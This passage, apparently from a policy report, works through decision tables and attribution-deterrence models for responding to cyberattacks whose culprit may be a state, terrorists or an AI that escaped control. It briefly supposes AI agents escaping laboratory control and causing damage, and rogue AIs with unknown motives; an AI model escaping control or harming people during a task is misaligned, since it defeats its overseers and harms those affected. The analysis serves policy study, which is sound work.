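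Choosing the response that suits the most likely culprit isn't enough when there are several suspects and possible responses. The table shows invented losses, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a crisis like the one in Robot Insurgency. It leaves out other explanations to keep the calculations short.

| Response | China did it (50%) | Terrorists did it (20%) | An AI escaped control (30%) | Expected loss |
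|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 10 | 90 | 100 | 53 |
| Work closely with China | 80 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Harden defences and keep investigating | 40 | 30 | 40 | 38 |

Hardening defences is the best choice here because it is never disastrous, although a different response would be better if the government knew who the culprit was. Confronting China is the worst choice, even though China is the most probable culprit. If the other two explanations stay equally likely relative to each other, the government should work with China when the probability that China is responsible is below 39 per cent, and confront it only when that probability is above 67 per cent.

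### When to wait for one more clue

A clue is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that a suspect is guilty and must be 80 per cent sure before punishing it. If the harm of sparing a guilty suspect (G) is 1 and the harm of punishing an innocent one (C) is 4, sparing this suspect has an expected harm of 0.7, and punishing it has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4, or 1.2. Without further evidence, the government should spare the suspect.

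Investigators now offer to search a hosting company's logs. They would find a matching session 80 per cent of the time if the suspect is guilty and 5 per cent of the time if it is innocent. A match would raise the probability of guilt to 97 per cent, so the government would punish the suspect. Finding nothing would lower it to 33 per cent, so the government would not. It could still make two mistakes:

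- It spares a guilty suspect whose session the search missed. This has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and costs 1.
- It punishes an innocent suspect because of a false match. This has a probability of 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015, and costs 4.

The search lowers the expected loss from 0.7 to 0.2 (0.14 + 0.06). That reduction of 0.5 is half the loss from letting a guilty suspect go. If each day of delay adds a loss of 0.05, the government should be willing to wait up to ten days for the search.

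The value of the same search depends on how sure the government already is.

| Probability of guilt before the search | Best choice without it | Expected cost without it | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Spare | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | Spare | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 70% | Spare | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 80% | Either | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 90% | Punish | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 95% | Punish | 0.2 | 0 |

The search is most useful when the probability of guilt is at the threshold, where the government is least sure what to do. It is useless when the probability is 95 per cent, because even an empty result would lower it only to 80 per cent, which would not change the decision. A weak clue can also be useless. If a clue would turn up 60 per cent of the time when the suspect is guilty and 40 per cent of the time when the suspect is innocent, finding it would raise a probability of 70 per cent only to 78, still below the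 threshold.

The harm from delay depends mainly on what happens in the meantime. Players in Robot Insurgency said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. That makes sense if the response would stop further attacks whoever was behind them, as isolating an infected data centre might. It is a poor reason to retaliate against China, because retaliation wouldn't stop an AI that nobody controls and could lose the United States help it needs. A government can also reduce the harm from waiting by taking protective measures first. It can usually retaliate later, but it can't take back a strike on the wrong country. However, it can't count on a quick inquiry. The one into the Hugging Face attack took ten days, but the RubyGems inquiry took four months.

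### How suspicion of one state can tempt others

Potential attackers can anticipate whom a government will blame, and *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models the consequences. In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them has an opportunity to attack at any time. The defender sees a signal, meaning all the evidence about whether an attack happened and who carried it out. This signal can lead the defender to see an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker.

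Retaliating against the guilty attacker brings the defender a benefit, y. Retaliating against an innocent party brings y − 1, which is a loss because y is less than 1. The defender therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.2, the threshold is again 80 per cent.

Each attacker compares its gain from attacking, x, with the extra risk of retaliation that an attack would bring. For each signal, let a be the probability of the signal if this attacker strikes, b its probability if nobody does, and r the chance that the defender then retaliates against this attacker. It attacks if

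x > the sum of (a − b) × r over all signals

where suffering retaliation costs 1. Subtracting b matters because an attacker that would suffer retaliation after a false alarm anyway has less to lose by attacking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain signal follows 80 per cent of attacks by state B and 10 per cent of attacks by state A, and never occurs otherwise. If the two attack equally often, the signal means an 89 per cent chance that B is responsible, and the defender retaliates. If A starts attacking three times as often, the same signal means only a 73 per cent chance that it was B, and the defender does not retaliate. B then has more reason to attack, although its methods and the defender's evidence have not changed.

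Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less and some may attack more. They criticise the 2018 US cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, and warn in the magazine article *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that this focus tempts other adversaries and risks retaliation against the wrong party. They would direct extra threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, not necessarily the most aggressive ones. An adversary may be easy to deter because its attacks are easy to attribute or because it responds strongly to a threat.

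The model also predicts that, other things being equal, a forger will imitate a state that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect, identify and mimic. North Korea fitted much of that description when Russian intelligence officers planted its signature in Olympic Destroyer. But that is one well-known case, and the model is a proof about calculating players, not a measurement of what real governments do. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* cites doubt about the source as the reason the United States did not retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of thefts from US military networks in the early 2000s. Doubt may well have contributed, but states also tend to tolerate spying more than destruction.

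### When better detection weakens deterrence

Better evidence would always help the defender if attackers didn't react to it. Baliga and colleagues give two examples in which attackers do react and the defender faces more attacks as a result.

In one example, Iran is the defender and retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack it, and it can receive two signals. At first, two-thirds of Israeli attacks produce signal 1 and Iran misses the rest. Saudi attacks are equally likely to produce signal 1, produce signal 2 or go unnoticed. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Signal 1 therefore means a 76 per cent chance that Israel attacked, and signal 2 can only come from a Saudi attack, so Iran retaliates after either signal.

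Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks produce signal 2. At the old rates of attack, signal 2 now means only a 38 per cent chance that Saudi Arabia was responsible, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees that signal. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that produce signal 1 are then Saudi, and the probability that Israel was responsible after signal 1 falls to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

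The other example has one potential attacker, North Korea, and a defender, the United States, that retaliates only if guilt is at least as probable as innocence. An alarm follows 75 per cent of attacks but also goes off 25 per cent of the time when nobody has attacked. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. Then American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of its attacks. If North Korea kept attacking at the old rate, the probability of its guilt after an alarm without the code would fall from 50 to 40 per cent, and the United States would not retaliate in those cases. North Korea therefore attacks more often, and in the new equilibrium it does so a third of the time.

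A fingerprint for one country's AI models could have the same effect if investigators treated its absence as a sign of innocence. But Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence always improves if the defender reduces false alarms or detects more attacks that it can attribute correctly. The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. In a third example, commitment raises the chance of retaliation after the clearer of two signals from 50 to 75 per cent, and lowers it after the vaguer one from 50 per cent to zero. Threatening to punish every suspicious event would be worse, because once the threat had deterred most real attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms would be false.

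### If the source may be an accident

The attackers in this model all choose to attack. The closest case to an accident is a false alarm, such as one in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The party's Michigan branch had in fact hired hackers to simulate a Russian attack. But a runaway AI test can do real damage, and the victim's only mistake may be believing that someone intended it.

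To a state considering an attack, the two are much alike, because both produce suspicious signals that it didn't cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine out of ten incidents of a certain kind are attacks by one state and the tenth is a laboratory accident. The victim is then 90 per cent sure that the state is responsible, and it retaliates if it is more than 80 per cent sure. If laboratories have three such accidents for every nine attacks, the victim is only 75 per cent sure and doesn't retaliate. Careless laboratories would therefore make it safer for states to attack. If companies promptly admitted two of the three accidents and proved them from their logs, the unexplained incidents would again be nine attacks to one accident.

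The possibility of an accident also raises the standard of proof for retaliation. A government might be 90 per cent sure that a foreign military unit was running an agent, and 80 per cent sure that, if so, the unit intended the harm. The probability of a deliberate attack by that unit is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If the threshold for retaliation is 80 per cent, an analyst who considers only the 90 per cent figure would wrongly recommend it.

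A guilty state can try to exploit this by claiming an accident. Baliga and colleagues leave communication out of their model, but they note that a suspect would send only messages that minimise its chance of facing retaliation. Such a claim therefore means little unless outsiders can check it.

Threats can't deter an accident already under way, but they can affect how carefully a laboratory contains its tests. A government could penalise laboratories for any harm their tests cause, intended or not, and would then need to prove only who ran the model. The penalty for concealing an accident would have to be higher than the penalty for admitting one, or companies would have a reason to keep quiet. Deterring escaped agents is harder, because nobody may know what they want to keep or avoid. The players in Robot Insurgency asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's motives so that they could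 communicate with it.
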